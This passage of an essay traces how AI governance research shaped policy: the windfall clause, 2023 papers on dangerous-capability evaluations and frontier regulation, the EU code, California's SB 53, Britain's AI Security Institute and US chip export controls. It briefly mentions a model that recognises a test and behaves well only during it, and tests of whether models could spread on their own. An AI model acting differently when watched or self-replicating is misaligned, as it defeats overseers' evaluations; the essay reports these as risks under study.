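No AI company appears to have adopted the clause by late 2026. The reference page still described it as "a proposed mechanism" when it was last edited, in May 2025. The closest equivalent was the cap OpenAI announced in March 2019 on what investors and employees could earn, with anything above it going to the company's non-profit parent. But OpenAI announced the cap before O'Keefe gave his talk, and dropped it when it restructured in 2025. O'Keefe had joined OpenAI by 2023, so the company employed someone who understood the clause.

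Investors might avoid a company that signed the clause, because it had promised to give away its largest profits, and this would help less generous rivals win. O'Keefe and his colleagues suggested that a signatory could donate shares instead of cash, and could still sell new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall. Another critic feared that a chief executive who expected to direct the donations would have more reason to race for the profits. To address this, the report proposed giving the money to a trust outside the company's control.

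The proposal got partway along the impact path: it produced a finding and reached some readers, but it didn't lead to a decision. The work may still have been worthwhile, since a small chance of redistributing trillions of dollars could have justified a few researchers' time. That chance has probably shrunk, though, because the promise becomes more expensive as large AI profits become more likely.

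### Two papers on frontier AI

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Leung co-wrote two papers that have much more in common with later policy. They appeared four years after her talk, so they are evidence of what the field did later, not of what it had achieved by 2019.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that developers should test whether a model can cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. Their examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, persuasion, obtaining weapons and recognising when it is being tested. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals.

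The results would inform decisions about whether to continue training, who should get access and how tightly to guard the model. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted governments to require outside audits. They warned against trusting the tests too much, partly because a model that recognised a test might behave well only during the test.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and models spread quickly. Meta, for example, released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. They proposed safety standards, ways to enforce them, and reporting requirements that would let regulators see what companies were building. Their strictest option was to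 require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one, although they thought this might be too heavy a burden for the models of the time.

Governments have since adopted several similar measures. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. By September 2026, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but Meta was not among them. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

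California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is binding. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but has no regulation to enforce.

| Proposal in the 2023 papers | EU code | California's SB 53 | UK AI Security Institute |
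|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Signatories test throughout a model's life | Developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Runs its own tests |
| Outside scrutiny | Required before release, with exemptions | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Provides it, but cannot insist on access |
| Reports to government | Safety framework, model report, serious incidents | Serious incidents and some risk assessments | Cannot require them |
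| Licence to develop or deploy | No | No | No |

The EU code is the closest match. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the authorities a report on its risks, its safeguards and any external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Decoder reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The final text lets a company skip outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

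A close match could still be a coincidence, because many people had the same ideas. Before Shevlane and colleagues published, an outside team had already tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread on their own. Anderljung and colleagues cited official plans for monitoring AI that were already under way in Brussels and London. The AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, so the code's drafters would have had to cover testing even if neither paper had existed.

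Who drafted the code is better evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper on evaluation, was one of three chairs responsible for the safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the six vice-chairs. So they could bring the papers' ideas directly into the text. But they would presumably have held much the same views without writing the papers, and the draft went through several rounds of comments from companies, campaign groups and other experts.

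Citations add little evidence of influence. The code's recitals, which set out its principles, cite EU laws but no research, as one would expect of a quasi-legal text. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites *Frontier AI Regulation* for its overview of possible requirements, alongside British, European and American official documents. However, Anderljung co-wrote both papers, so this self-citation doesn't show that a government used the work.

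Shared wording is slightly more informative. The British government published guidance on "frontier AI safety" within months of the paper, and California put "frontier" in the title of its law. The EU used a different term, "systemic risk". But Shevlane and colleagues had already used "frontier" in much the same sense, and AI companies used it too. The word is a sign that legislators were listening to this circle of people, but we can't tell from it which person or paper they had in mind.

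Britain's AI Security Institute has also studied capabilities similar to those on the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. It has examined how AI models persuade people, and has compared the cyberattack skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to have this kind of information, but the institute is not a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

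### From research to government

Leung, who went from GovAI to OpenAI and then into government, is the clearest link between the early research and the institute. The Cabinet Office says she played a leading role in establishing the institute and helped build its technical research capability and programme of work. Leung, who had co-written the list of dangerous capabilities, therefore had considerable say over what a government tested.

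In January 2021 the investor Matt Clifford spent more than two hours on his podcast discussing Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, which he called superb. The episode was titled *What does history tell us about the future of AI?* Clifford later helped to set up the institute and advised the Prime Minister on AI before Leung did. This shows that a future decision-maker took an interest in the thesis long before governments were competing for AI experts, but it doesn't prove that the thesis changed a decision.

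Others from GovAI took similar routes. By 2023 Dafoe was at Google DeepMind and O'Keefe at OpenAI. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on the subject, wrote in a careers guide from around 2022 that GovAI had been particularly successful at giving early support to people who went on to do governance research at leading AI companies.

Such able people might have reached influential posts without GovAI. Even if Leung had not, the government would have appointed someone else, who might have done much the same things. If, for example, she had a 60% chance of getting a comparable post without GovAI, and the next candidate would have achieved 80% as much, GovAI's expected contribution through her appointment would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 8% of the value of her work there.

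The best reply is that suitable candidates were scarce. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs of the EU code's safety chapter described the market for top AI experts willing to work in government as extremely tight. They said the British institute had competed by using its own headhunters, paying far more than government normally does and hiring quickly. If the next candidate would have achieved only 40% as much, GovAI's contribution in the example rises to 24%. The calculation also leaves out any influence GovAI may have had on what Leung wanted to do in office.

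But some of her work in government had little obvious connection with the questions GovAI was asking in 2019. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government tries to speed up the building of data centres. A minister's thanks to a departing adviser are bound to be generous. If people are the field's main product, a funder has to judge everything they do in office, including work it would not have funded.

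### From companies to regulation

Influence is useful only if the advice is good, and Leung's emphasis changed considerably. In her 2018 talk on companies, she argued that governments were ill-equipped to lead in the early stages. Laws are written as if a technology were fixed when it is still changing, and a national government has little control over a global industry. Officials also lacked the expertise to judge where AI was going, so they would probably either clamp down out of fear or act too late.

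Companies had the expertise and already operated worldwide. Leung thought that profit, if not kindness, could push them in the right direction, because badly designed regulation is expensive and a public backlash drives away customers and staff. One of her precedents came from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order had begun screening voluntarily for dangerous requests. A couple of years later, the US government adopted the practice as policy.

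By July 2019 Leung was stressing that company self-governance would not be enough, and *Frontier AI Regulation* made the same case in 2023. She was one of the three authors who both set the paper's direction and contributed writing and research. The paper still called self-regulation an important first step. Leung had already said in 2018 that companies could not pass laws and that outsiders were often needed to check compliance.

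One of her 2018 premises has since weakened. The British institute recruited leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which suggests that a government can acquire technical knowledge if it is willing to pay. But her point still applied in Brussels. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was assigned to track frontier developments.

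Several people who wrote the 2023 papers worked for the companies that the rules would cover, and licensing could protect those companies from smaller competitors. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can strengthen established companies and that regulators may come to serve the industry they oversee. They suggested subsidies to help smaller firms comply, and waiting periods before former regulators could take jobs in the industry. These safeguards make the proposal more credible, but it would still be odd to treat a company employee's advice on regulation as disinterested.

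### Chips and rivalry with China

AI Safety Fundamentals judged that AI strategy research had produced "some major, recent successes" but "not many". Of its four examples, three had mainly changed researchers' own views: forecasts of when very powerful AI might arrive, studies of whether it would arrive gradually, and more concrete proposals for governing it. The fourth was research on the semiconductor supply chain by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET had arguably established that controlling a few bottlenecks in chip production was a promising way to reduce AI risks.

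That research is the best documented of the four, and its effects are the most disputed. Carrick Flynn, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a CSET brief in February 2020 that recommended tighter controls on semiconductor exports. That September Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and also formerly of the institute, urged Congress to work with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Saif Khan of CSET made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the White House's National Security Council the next month. Matheny also took a White House post. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

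Here the advice came before the decision, and some of the advisers were in government when the decision was made. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts, but it doesn't establish how much the research mattered. American officials had their own reasons to want an advantage over China, and the rules referred to weapons design and surveillance. A national commission on AI had also recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips, but Matheny was a member, so the commission was not an independent source.

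The controls seem to conflict with the article in which Leung, Dafoe and Fischer called export controls a poor tool for AI. The two views are compatible if chips are easier to control than software. But the Oxford researchers' views on export controls varied from person to person and over time.

People in the effective altruism movement disagree about whether this work restrained or intensified the rivalry. Its defenders point out that CSET's early research showed Chinese AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed, which gave officials less reason to race. They find the chip controls harder to classify, because the controls slowed China without directly speeding up American development. Critics reply that the controls were meant to beat China and gave it a reason to treat AI as a race.

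The argument resumed after a congressional commission on China proposed a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Some blamed Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that the United States had to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had ties to effective altruism, and one critic thought the essay's harm might outweigh all the good the movement had done. Others objected that Aschenbrenner did not speak for them and that most effective altruists working on AI safety opposed an arms race. One person who checked the commission's witnesses found only two from an organisation close to the movement, CSET, and neither had clearly argued for or against a race.

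Much of the rest of the dispute depends on recollection and rumour. Some participants had heard that influential policy staff in the movement privately favoured a hard line on China, but one of them thought this was only about 50% likely to be true. Another remembered that the mainstream view, until shortly before ChatGPT appeared, was in favour of beating China. If so, officials may have been acting on advice that the community had since abandoned.

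The two sides also disagree about values, which better records would not settle. One side argued that encouraging a race is wrong even if there is only a 5% chance that AI will be hard to control. According to a critic's reconstruction, the other side reasoned that an AI controlled by the Chinese government would be about as bad as one that nobody controlled. On that view, racing is justified if it lowers the chance of a Chinese-controlled AI by more than it raises the chance of an uncontrolled one. People who think life under a Chinese-controlled AI would still be mostly good for most people would need a far larger reduction in its likelihood before they accepted the risk.
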